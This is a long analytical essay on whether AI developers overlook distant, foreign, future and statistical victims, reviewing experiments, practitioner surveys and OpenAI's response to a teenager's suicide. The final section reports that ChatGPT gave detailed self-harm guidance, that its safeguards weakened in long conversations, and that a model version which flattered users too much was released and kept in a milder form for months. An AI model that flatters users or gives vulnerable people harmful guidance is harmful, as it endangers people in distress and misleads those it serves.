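Detecting an effect as large as the one on the callers (*d* = 1) takes 16 people per group. The loss to statistical victims would probably be smaller than the gain to the person met, because the time given to that person could come from many other tasks. Detecting a loss of *d* = 0.2 would take 392 people per group.

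Developers on the same team also influence one another, so the researchers would have to assign whole teams to each group. If differences between teams accounted for a tenth of the variation in how developers spend their time, using teams of six would raise the required sample by half, to 588 developers, or 98 teams, in each group. A large software company could run this trial on its own staff. A university laboratory would more likely pay individual developers to rank an invented backlog, which would be cheaper but would not involve a manager or a deadline.

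## Experiments on foreign and future victims

Developers are least likely to meet victims who live abroad or in the future. In experiments, members of the public tend to do less for both groups, sometimes because they care less about them and sometimes because they doubt that the harm will happen. It is hard to tell which reason applies.

### Neighbours, compatriots and foreigners

In *How far is the suffering?*, Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018) tested whether distance matters less when donors can identify the victim. In their one experiment with real money, 214 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel received 10 shekels each and read about a desperately ill student who needed an expensive drug. The researchers told some readers that he belonged to their own department, some that he attended their university and some only that he lived in their country. Half of the readers also saw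 his initials.

| What readers shared with the ill student | Average donation without initials (shekels) | Average donation with initials (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| Department | 8.18 | 7.88 |
| University | 7.46 | 7.89 |
| Country | 5.78 | 8.60 |

Distance reduced donations only among readers who had not seen the initials. The evidence is weak because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant. An experiment with imaginary donations to a sick child found the same pattern.

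They also surveyed 135 students and former students in Italy a week after the 2016 Amatrice earthquake. People who felt far from the disaster were less willing to help the survivors as a group, but no less willing to help one named young man. Their actual distance in kilometres made no difference. Some may have said they felt far away because they did not want to give.

If the pattern is real, it supports personal contact, because getting to know a distant victim would remove the disadvantage of distance. But large replications have found almost no average benefit from identifying a victim, so a study in which two initials appear to matter this much deserves caution. Readers also felt less responsible for a more distant student, and the initials did not clearly change this.

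*Factors impacting effective altruism*, a registered report by Chan and Feldman, tested whether nationality affects giving. It repeated four 2011 studies by Baron and Szymanska with 1,403 American participants, each of whom completed one of the four. In two of the studies, participants divided imaginary money between a charity for children in their own country and one for equally needy children elsewhere. They gave their own country about 62 percent when the other children lived "around the world", and 63 to 65 percent when they lived in India, Africa or Latin America.

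In another of the studies, the American children also lived far away, in a distant part of the country. Participants knew none of the children and were asked for the right division "ignoring your own feelings". They still favoured their compatriots, so neither acquaintance nor physical distance can fully explain the preference. A team with the same preference would underweight foreign victims even if it worked entirely from statistics.

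These figures do not measure how much less participants valued a foreign child. The charities were equally effective, so every division of the money would have helped the same number of children. Participants also tended to split their donations. They gave about 19 percent to a charity that needed $12,500 to save a life when another could save one for $10,000. To find out how people weigh the two groups, researchers would have to make them choose between unequal benefits, such as helping 100 children at home or 150 abroad.

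### One life now or forty-four in a century

The economists Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed about 2,600 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991 (*Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, 1994). They asked people to choose between two pollution programmes, supposing the government could afford only one. For example, one programme might save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. By varying the numbers and dates, they estimated how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today.

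If people discount future lives at a constant yearly rate *d*, then *N* lives saved in *T* years are worth one life today when:

N = e^(dT), so d = ln(N) ÷ T

| Years until the lives are saved (*T*) | Future lives equal to one today (*N*) | Implied yearly rate (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 25 | 6 | 7% |
| 100 | 44 | 4% |

The rate falls as the delay grows. If people applied the five-year rate over a century, they would value one life today as much as about 17 million future lives, instead of 44. A developer who shared the median respondent's view would treat a harm to 10,000 people in 25 years like a harm to about 1,700 people now.

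Nearly half of respondents would rather save 100 people now than 7,000 in a century, while about one in ten chose a programme that saved people in the future even when it saved fewer lives.

The reasons people gave make these numbers hard to interpret. Among those in the Washington area who always chose to save lives now, 32 percent said that people should live day by day. Another 31 percent thought technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 percent said the future was uncertain. So nearly half gave a reason to doubt that the future programme would make the promised difference, although the question stated how many lives it would save. Someone who expects a cure for cancer within 25 years can choose the present programme and still value future lives as much as present ones.

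*Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003) supports this interpretation. Its survey asked 401 people about present and future lives in several ways. The answers varied widely because some questions prompted people to think about considerations such as uncertainty, while others suppressed those considerations. With many wordings, people showed no preference for the current generation.

An organisation can also set a rule for how much future lives count, whatever its staff feel. Resources for the Future's *discounting human lives*, in which two of the researchers recount the telephone surveys, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency did this when regulating asbestos. The agency discounted the future costs of its regulations but counted every life saved equally, whenever the death would have occurred. In 1991 an appeals court overturned the regulations, partly for that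 reason.

People may also favour the present because they have to answer to others who are alive now. *People prefer joint outcome prosocial resource distribution towards future others* reports an experiment in which participants who divided resources between themselves and one future person were fairly generous. Two suggested explanations are that nobody else in the present had a stake in the decision and could criticise them, and that the recipient was a specific individual. Developers have managers and customers who can object, so they might be less generous than these participants.

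### Judging human extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to test whether people consider future generations at all. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

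Parfit thought the step from 80 percent of people dying to everyone dying was greater than the step from nobody dying to 80 percent dying. The earlier step involves four times as many immediate deaths, but humanity could recover from it, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Most participants disagreed with Parfit, although changes to the question moved many towards his view.

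| Version of the question | British participants who thought the final step was greater | American participants who thought the final step was greater |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity will have a very long and happy future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

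The percentages include only participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. All the changes made a statistically significant difference except the sterility change among American participants.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the death and suffering of the immediate victims and neglect the long term. Contact-based ethics raises a similar worry, that a developer absorbed in the problems of present users might forget later generations. But participants neglected the long term when asked only the basic question, without meeting a victim. A short reminder reduced this neglect considerably, although some participants may have taken it as a hint about the expected answer.

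Participants compared outcomes, not risks, so doubt about whether a catastrophe will happen cannot explain these answers. But some may have doubted that the future would be worth having, which would help explain why the promise of a happy future had the largest effect. Others may think that nobody suffers a loss by never being born, and for them choosing the first step need not be an oversight.

In the studies reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely extinction was within about a century, and how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. The median American estimated a 5 percent chance and set the threshold at 30 percent. In China the figures were 15 and 40 percent. So most people in both countries thought extinction was too unlikely to be the highest priority.

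Doubt alone probably doesn't explain such a high threshold. With a world population of about eight billion, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, just behind law and order and ahead of transport and car crashes.

To test whether the threshold really determined people's priorities, the researchers tried to lower it. Before asking about extinction, they asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. This was a version of unit asking, a technique that makes donors consider one child before a group. It lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. Yet when participants compared extinction with healthcare, education and other issues, this half gave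 it no more priority than the others did. If they had set priorities by comparing their estimate with their threshold, its priority should have risen.

In another experiment, some participants took a 10 to 15 minute lesson on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size. They gave extinction the same priority as participants who had no lesson, but their median estimate of its probability was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the group without the lesson. Priorities may not depend on probability, but the lesson also taught that unlikely disasters can deserve priority, which could have offset the effect of the lower estimates.

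Neither experiment rules out the possibility that participants doubted prevention would work. In one of the American samples, 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they could still have expected the money to do more good if spent on hospitals.

### Warnings about AI

Public debate about AI has mostly been about the opposite danger, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none.

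Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was not quite significant after correction for the number of tests. It did not appear again in the third experiment, which was larger.

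Participants worried more about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the third experiment, they rated existential outcomes as less likely than immediate ones, which suggests they worried less about existential outcomes because they doubted these would happen. But they also rated the two as roughly equal in impact if they did occur. Human extinction would be much worse than biased software or lost jobs, so scope insensitivity may have played a part too. The rating scale may also explain the similar impact ratings, because someone who had given job losses eight out of ten had only two points left to express how much worse extinction would be. The question about likelihood covered only the next ten years, so it would have missed anyone who expected a catastrophe later.

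Whether contact harms distant victims depends on whether attention to near harms reduces concern about distant ones. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help to answer this, because one group read only about immediate harms, but their article concentrates on the reverse effect, the distraction hypothesis.

Concern about one harm need not reduce concern about another, but a team has limited hours to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, makes a similar point about institutions, arguing that the experiments leave open how existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

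Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which warnings might make people act. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which message in each set would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition, and which would make them least likely. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

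The researchers work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously and hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules that also reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want the existential messages to fail. But their goal of mobilising the public did give them a reason to look for persuasive messages rather than to find out what people believe.

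A low score means only that people preferred the other messages. They may have thought extinction unlikely, failed to grasp its scale or believed that a petition could not prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, which suggests that the prospect of mass death was not the only thing that put people off.

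Experts' concerns do not simply follow severity either. The 272 specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also chose the three kinds of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The category of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 for concern but 20th for severity. The specialists could reasonably have been more concerned about it because they thought it likely. The two rankings also came from different groups, since everyone chose among all 24 risks but rated severity only within their own field.

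### Telling doubt from neglect

Disputes about catastrophic AI are often about probability. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate handles such risks, quotes a *Washington Post* piece that dismissed extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". A critic who believes this can still accept that extinction would be terrible.

Suppose a team can either repair a fault that will certainly harm 40 people or prevent an accident that would harm 10,000 people equally badly. The repair should come first if the accident's probability is below 0.4 percent, because the accident's expected number of victims is then below 40. A developer who puts the probability at 0.1 percent expects 10 victims and is right, by her own estimate, to start with the repair. A colleague who puts it at 10 percent expects 1,000 victims and would be neglecting them if he made the same choice, even though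 his backlog would look identical to hers.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by controlling what people believe or by asking them about it.

| What the researchers do | Result if doubt explains the preference for near harms | Result if neglect of size explains it |
|---|---|---|
| State both probabilities and check that participants accept them | The preference disappears | The preference remains |
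| Ask how bad each harm would be if it happened | People rate the larger harm as much worse | People rate the two harms about equally |
| Multiply the number of distant victims by ten without changing the probability | The harm's priority rises sharply | The harm's priority barely changes |

The telephone surveys showed that researchers need to check whether participants accept the stated probabilities. Even participants who accept them may favour near victims for reasons other than doubting the harm or ignoring the number of victims. Americans who favoured American children, for example, knew that the foreign children were equally needy. Researchers can isolate this preference by changing only where or when the victims live and keeping the probability and number of victims the same.

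Researchers who cannot control people's beliefs can still measure them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 that asked about the risk from AI and the priority of reducing it, before and after the event. Such data can show whether people who came to think a catastrophe more likely also gave more priority to preventing it. People who attend such a talk are not typical, but a company could ask its developers the same two questions before and after a briefing.

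Meeting a victim can also give a developer a good reason to change her estimate. Once the blind recruiter has demonstrated the fault in the ranking page, nobody on the team can doubt that it exists. The shortlisting records can provide similar assurance about the older applicants, but nothing comparable exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. A team that puts the recruiter first after meeting her may therefore be responding to better evidence rather than to sympathy. A trial could test this by comparing developers who meet her with developers who read the same facts in a letter, and asking both groups how sure they are that the fault is real. If both were equally sure but only the teams that had met her gave the repair higher priority, something about the meeting other than the evidence would have influenced them.

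## Whom AI developers consult, and what they hear

The imaginary developers of the ranking software learned of the screen-reader fault because someone arranged an interview with a recruiter. Real teams also hear mostly from people someone has chosen. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners and found that teams often involved their product's users but seldom involved the other people it affected.

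### Who gets a meeting

The practitioners answered most questions about one system they had worked on, so they were describing a real project rather than good practice in general. Their teams had involved end-users in 58 percent of cases and domain experts, the next most common outsiders, in 23 percent. Teams much less often involved people who do not use the system, although many practitioners knew it affected these people.

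| Group | Practitioners who said their system affected the group | Practitioners who said their team involved the group |
|---|---|---|
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

At least two-thirds of the practitioners whose systems affected non-users had therefore not involved non-users, and at least six in seven of those whose systems affected the public had not involved the public. These practitioners knew the groups existed but may not have known how the systems harmed them.

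Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. They found no significant difference for users, non-users or the public, and concluded that whether a group was affected had no bearing on whether it was involved. The sample is too small to establish this, because only about 14 practitioners had involved affected non-users. If seven of them came from the 42 or so whose systems affected non-users, and seven from the other 88, the first group would have been twice as likely to involve non-users, but the difference would still not have been statistically significant.

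About three-quarters of the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest came from the researchers' online networks. Most participants were men based in Britain. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who cared about it, so teams in general may meet non-users even less often than the survey found. But programmers may not know whom colleagues in other departments have interviewed, which would make the survey's figures too low.

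Stakeholders often took part by trying out something the team had already built. The most common methods were prototype testing (42 percent) and usability testing (41 percent). The researchers also interviewed ten practitioners, eight of whom said that most contact with outsiders came late in the project. None said that users or affected non-users had helped decide the system's purpose, and nearly all said that their own managers or a customer's had set it.

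### Why companies choose users

Practitioners gave mostly commercial reasons for involving stakeholders. They wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58 percent), make the product easier to use (48 percent) or meet customers' expectations (41 percent). Only 14 percent wanted to increase public trust, and 11 percent wanted to give people affected by the system some say in it. One interviewee said their managers cared only about "the fact that they're going to buy it".

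The law also influenced whom teams consulted. Only 28 percent of practitioners involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this second in importance among their reasons. Half the interviewees mentioned legal considerations, and one described asking domain experts for approval so that the company would not break the law. So companies do spend time on people who are not customers when ignoring them could be expensive.

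This supports the explanation that whom developers meet depends on commercial interests. Employers buy the ranking company's software and their recruiters use it, so the company could lose a sale if a recruiter cannot use the ranking page. An older applicant who misses a shortlist is not a customer and has no contract to cancel.

Developers share responsibility with managers for choosing which stakeholders to involve. When asked who made that decision, 44 percent of practitioners named the development team, compared with 35 percent each for senior executives and the legal department. Some developers probably share their managers' priorities, and others may invite the people they already know how to reach.

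Reaching non-users can be difficult even for people with no commercial motive. Ajmani and colleagues observe that efforts to give people a say in AI usually concentrate on those with a clear, direct connection to a system. Projects on child welfare software, for instance, have involved social workers, government officials and affected parents. Researchers can find those parents even though they are not customers, but it is much harder to consult everyone whose online writing has helped train a language model. Ajmani and colleagues point out that designers have little opportunity to interact with such people, and that methods for getting informed consent from a small group may not work for a huge one.

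A company whose product scans faces in the street has difficulty contacting the people it scans. The ranking company could not use that excuse, since it has a CV and an email address for every applicant.

Research projects usually have nothing to sell, so they offer a partial test of the commercial explanation. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about software that people outside the research team had helped to develop. In most of the projects, these people had no influence over the main objectives, so commerce cannot be the only reason that stakeholders have little power. The review does not show whether researchers are better than companies at finding non-users.

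### Where a developer's responsibility ends

Developers who are unsure what is right seldom ask the people affected. In 2022 an interviewer asked 40 AI developers in several countries where they had gone, or would go, for help with an ethical dilemma. Fifteen named colleagues, 11 named their managers and nine said there was nowhere to go. Only one would have asked the community their system affected, and nobody would have consulted a code of ethics. These answers do not show how often the developers met stakeholders, since a team could test its product with users every week and still take its moral questions to the manager.

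One of the 40, a developer who worked in robotics, worried that the research would eventually put people in the developer's own community out of work. Here a personal connection drew attention to a future harm, contrary to what critics of contact would expect. The developer did not seek help, because the incentives at work rewarded research output and not the community's well-being.

The way companies divide up software can narrow responsibility further. Engineers build large systems from modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. In a summary of *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022) published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus explain that someone who works on one module may not know whether the data used earlier were biased or how somebody will use the product later. Without that knowledge, it is harder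 to feel responsible for either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the result, drawn from interviews with engineers, as people taking responsibility only for components they directly control and potentially ignoring harm elsewhere.

Modular work also affects which users developers meet. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second uses it to build a tool that reads CVs, and the ranking company buys that tool and sells its own software to employers. The first company's users are programmers at the second. An applicant who thinks the software has misread her CV will probably complain to the employer. If each company passes on half the complaints it receives, about one in eight will reach the company that trained the model. Its developers could interview their users diligently and still never speak to a job applicant.

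*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Most interviewees agreed that AI was already having large social and economic effects, but they struggled to say who was responsible. Their most common answer was to blame the data. One, who sold AI tools for customer service, described systems built as "bits on bits on bits on bits", so that nobody understood or took responsibility for the whole. When goals conflicted, as when a fairer model was less accurate, interviewees consistently thought somebody else should choose.

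A few disagreed. One developer insisted that colleagues could not blame bad data for bad results. Another interviewee stopped his own company from taking on a government project to automate decisions about university scholarships, apparently against his financial interest. Neither case seems to have depended on meeting a victim.

### From physical harm to biased data

Developers in earlier interviews had a much narrower idea of harm. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people working on AI at five companies, who mainly thought of harm as physical injury and often ignored systemic effects. For example, other drivers may, out of caution, behave differently near self-driving cars and confuse the cars' software. Some interviewees thought that a purely digital product, such as a tool for analysing business data, could do no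 direct harm.

The head of development at a small healthcare company took a more personal view of responsibility than the others, and felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users. Vakkuri and colleagues attribute the difference to the possibility of physical harm rather than to closeness to patients. The company also had to follow strict regulations, which the interviewee said made the team think about ethics "even less", because somebody else had already settled the questions.

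Another interviewee, a designer at a large consulting firm, admitted to not having "really spoken" to the end-users. Developers spending too much time with users therefore cannot fully explain why these companies neglect systemic effects. The interviewee from a vehicle company had a broader standard than most, aiming to build a system that would do less harm than humans in the same situation. Applying that standard requires comparing rates of harm, which a developer could not learn from talking to a single victim.

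Six people are too few to show how common any of these attitudes was. The researchers also avoided asking directly about ethics in most of their questions, because people understand the word differently. Some interviewees may therefore have had concerns they did not mention.

A second small study suggests that working in healthcare may not be enough to broaden a developer's view. For *Implementing Ethics in AI*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people on three Finnish healthcare projects. None of the project teams had discussed how their system might affect stakeholders. The interviewees treated only physical harm as relevant, and thought their own systems could not cause any.

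One of those projects was a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation. A data analyst who worked on it recognised that it could affect how a region distributed money or lead a school to take useless action, but added that "no one is going to die because of it". The analyst had noticed a diffuse harm and given it little weight. That may have been right, since useless action by a school is much less serious than a death, but it would be a mistake to dismiss every non-physical harm this way, however many people it affected.

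Interviews with medical AI developers in 2024 suggest that some have become more aware of statistical harms. Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, held two focus groups with 13 people at five American academic institutions. The participants' main ethical worry was that training data did not represent all patients. One participant, who worked on radiation therapy, said that a model based only on the data the team had collected seemed unfair to Black and Asian patients. If the model led to worse treatment for these groups, that would be a statistical harm.

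The participants had learned about ethics mainly from published papers, journal reviewers, social media, supervisors and seminars. One had studied ethics at medical school but took it seriously in machine learning only after reviewers raised it. The participants worried about individual patients, but also about whether AI would replace doctors and whether regulators could test products before the technology changed. Fantus and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 40 employees of AI organisations, who also mentioned both disruption to health systems and violations of patients' privacy.

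Factors other than reading may explain why participants noticed harms, so the study does not show that reading about harm works better than meeting people. All 13 participants worked at academic institutions, where reviewers can reject a paper that ignores bias. Only one identified as white, and several were from Asian backgrounds, so some may have noticed the gaps in the data because people like themselves were missing from it. Awareness also varied. One participant admitted not knowing what the ethical problems were, and another preferred to concentrate on accuracy.

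Comparing the interviews from 2019 with those from 2021 onwards cannot reveal a trend, because they involved different countries, jobs and questions. Anthis and colleagues asked about topics taken from newspapers and Twitter, including job losses and biased algorithms, which may have prompted interviewees to discuss effects on society. But the later interviews do show that at least some AI developers think about harms other than physical injury.

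### What people raise when somebody asks

If the people whom developers consult mentioned only their own immediate problems, consulting a wider range of people would do little for distant victims. Researchers have tested which problems members of the public can think of, though the wording of the questions strongly influences the answers.

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) asked 251 students at two European universities which harms might follow from flaws in AI systems for hiring and for diagnosing disease. After a one-hour lecture, each student read two short scenarios and chose up to two harms per scenario from a list. In some scenarios the student was a patient or a job applicant, and in others a developer or an organisation that used the system. The researchers also put the same questions to the language model GPT-4 and pooled its answers with the students'.

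The respondents readily identified harms to individuals and groups who do not operate the system. In a scenario where a company had tested its hiring software on unrepresentative data, 72 percent said that an applicant could lose an opportunity. When a diagnostic system relied on a poor stand-in for what it was supposed to measure, 79 percent chose stereotyping as a harm to patients from marginalised groups. Real applicants and patients would find these harms much harder to identify, since nobody would have told them about the flaws.

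Respondents could not choose a systemic harm from the list they were given. The list came from an existing classification with five categories of harm, one of which covers effects on society, such as entrenching inequality in institutions or damaging the environment. Tantalaki and colleagues left this category out because such harms are diffuse and hard to trace to a particular decision in a system's development. That simplification is reasonable for an experiment, but a company that used the same list would find no systemic harms, however many people it consulted.

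The researchers also narrowed the exercise by reducing the many stakeholders GPT-4 initially suggested to four for each kind of system. The list of harms could also mislead respondents into choosing harms that weren't there. Some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. Most of the students were studying science or engineering, so their answers are guesses about what patients, applicants and companies would experience.

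In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave people more freedom. They asked 295 Americans to imagine uses for two technologies, one similar to the chatbots of the time and one set five to ten years in the future, with expert-level knowledge or better. Each participant picked one use and described in their own words what could go wrong if the technology failed or somebody misused it, and what would happen if nobody developed that use. They also said which groups would suffer most in each case.

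Mun and colleagues highlight distrust of institutions as one of the harms participants raised, even though the questions were about effects on "individuals". This harm is systemic, since it can weaken institutions that had nothing to do with the original product. Participants also worried about relying on technology to solve social problems. Mun and colleagues describe the harms participants raised as complementary to those on experts' lists, which is some evidence that consulting the public can reveal more than the complaints of individual users.

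The participants did not necessarily give these harms much weight. When they made a final judgement about whether a use should be developed, it depended more on what they expected to happen without it than on the harms and benefits of developing it. Someone might predict that an AI tutor would reduce trust in schools and still support it because they expected children without tutors to fall behind. Developers who consulted this person would hear about a systemic harm and be advised to accept it.

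People with only an indirect connection to AI can raise other problems. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about their frustrations. Some had contributed to AI systems without meaningful consent, a harm that could be diffuse because companies can collect data from almost anyone who writes online. The team recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists, so the interviewees were unusually likely to already have complaints. Other groups have objected without being asked. Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the threat AI posed to their jobs, and Reddit's moderators closed more than 8,000 of its forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms.

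The consultations differ too much to give a single count of distant harms, but their questions and answers can be compared. Anthropic's interviews with its own users, which produced a figure for existential risk, are a useful addition to that comparison.

| Exercise | Systemic harms | Foreign victims | Future harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tantalaki and colleagues: 251 students and GPT-4 | None, because the list excluded them | No category for them | No category for them |
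| Mun and colleagues: 295 Americans | Distrust of institutions is among the harms highlighted | None among the harms highlighted | Participants had to imagine AI five to ten years ahead |
| Anthropic: 80,508 users of Claude | Some people spoke about them, more speculatively than about other effects | People in 159 countries could speak for themselves | 6.7% raised existential risk |

People can talk about systemic and future harms when the questions leave room for them. But none of these exercises shows that people spontaneously think about victims in other countries, and the simplest way to hear about harms abroad seems to be to ask people who live there. How often people mention a harm is also a poor measure of how much they care about it. In the message experiments, for example, the best campaign warnings were not about the largest harms.

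Researchers designed these exercises to find out about harms or about people's hopes and fears for AI. A usability test gives people much less opportunity to raise these subjects. If the ranking company asks a recruiter to find three suitable candidates on a new screen, she will say whether she can find the buttons. She may have strong views about age discrimination, but it would be odd for her to bring them up.

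### Contact itself or contact with customers

No survey or interview study described here compares teams that meet many users with similar teams that meet few. If contact itself makes developers neglect distant victims, the teams that meet many users should pay less attention to those victims. If the neglect is due to commercial interests instead, it should be about equal in both kinds of team, because they have the same customers.

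The indirect evidence favours commercial motives, rather than contact with stakeholders itself, as the reason developers overlook systemic harms. Practitioners gave commercial reasons for involving people, and they involved users far more than other people they knew their systems affected. One designer had hardly spoken to users, yet people in that designer's industry still overlooked systemic effects. When researchers asked members of the public broader questions, some raised systemic harms, so talking to stakeholders doesn't have to produce only minor complaints about a product.

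The two explanations, commercial interest and personal contact, can also work together. The ranking company chooses to meet recruiters because their employers pay for the software. The developers then learn about the recruiters' problems in detail, but not the applicants'. In the next planning meeting, even a developer who cares equally about both groups has much more to say about recruiters. The contact with recruiters widens the gap in what the developers know, because without those meetings, they would know little about either group.

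Interviewing applicants as well would fix part of this. They could report that the application form logs them out, or that nobody will correct a CV the software has misread, but they could not report the age gap, which only a comparison of shortlisting rates can reveal. Meeting only customers is therefore not the main reason statistical harms go unnoticed, though a company with little interest in applicants also has little reason to ask for that comparison.

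Researchers could test the explanations by repeating Kallina and colleagues' survey and also asking how much time each team spent with users and which harms it had tried to fix. Comparing teams that sell similar products to similar customers would hold commercial incentives roughly constant. Teams that spend a lot of time with users may differ in other ways, such as having more staff, so this comparison would be less reliable than an experiment. Researchers could also compare these teams with public agencies that build their own software, because agencies don't lose sales by spending time on people who never use their products.

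Wider contact may also fail if a company does not intend to act on what it hears. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had felt pressure to "get the answers that we want". The same practitioner had identified and reported serious risks to a vulnerable group, and found that managers were prepared to "do a bit" when bad publicity threatened the company's numbers.

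## Cases in which nearness to victims shaped engineering priorities, and cases in which it did not

When a company learns a victim's name, lawyers and journalists often learn it at about the same time. If the company then changes its product, it may be acting out of concern about lawsuits or bad press rather than sympathy for the victim.

### From one death to a million users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for weeks. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, in what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the first suit of its kind against the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led the company to discuss the subject earlier than planned. The company acknowledged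 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it introduced them in September. In October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

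Here an estimate of unnamed cases followed a named one within about two months. Critics of relying on personal contact would have expected the company to help the victim it knew about and forget the rest.

Not all of the 1.2 million are victims of ChatGPT. Any product with as many users as ChatGPT will have many who are suicidal for other reasons, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with similar people who do not use the chatbot.

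The estimate is also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 0.15 percent of users actually have them, and a detector catches 80 percent of those users but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It would flag 960,000 people correctly and about 799,000 wrongly, so the measured share would be 0.22 percent.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the October changes by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice. In a set of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. These tests don't measure what happens to the person reading the chatbot's responses.

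### What the company knew before the lawsuit

Much of this work began before the Raines sued. OpenAI said it had started building tools for families earlier that year, and in early August it released GPT-5, a model it considered safer for people in distress. The lawsuit may have sped up the work, or only the announcements.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They found that staff had worried about vulnerable users since 2020, when another company's companion app, Replika, ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users was "not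 only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In March 2025, a wave of users also emailed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders directly to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But these users were delighted, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it could not tell how many others were in trouble.

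Before updating its model that April, OpenAI tried several versions on some of its users. They liked one version best and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version flattered people too much, but OpenAI released it anyway, on a Friday. Users complained loudly about the flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

OpenAI went back to the March version, which Altman himself counted among the updates that were too flattering, and kept it as the default until August. The fault that annoyed outspoken users lasted two days, but a milder form of it, which was more dangerous to people who never complained, lasted months.

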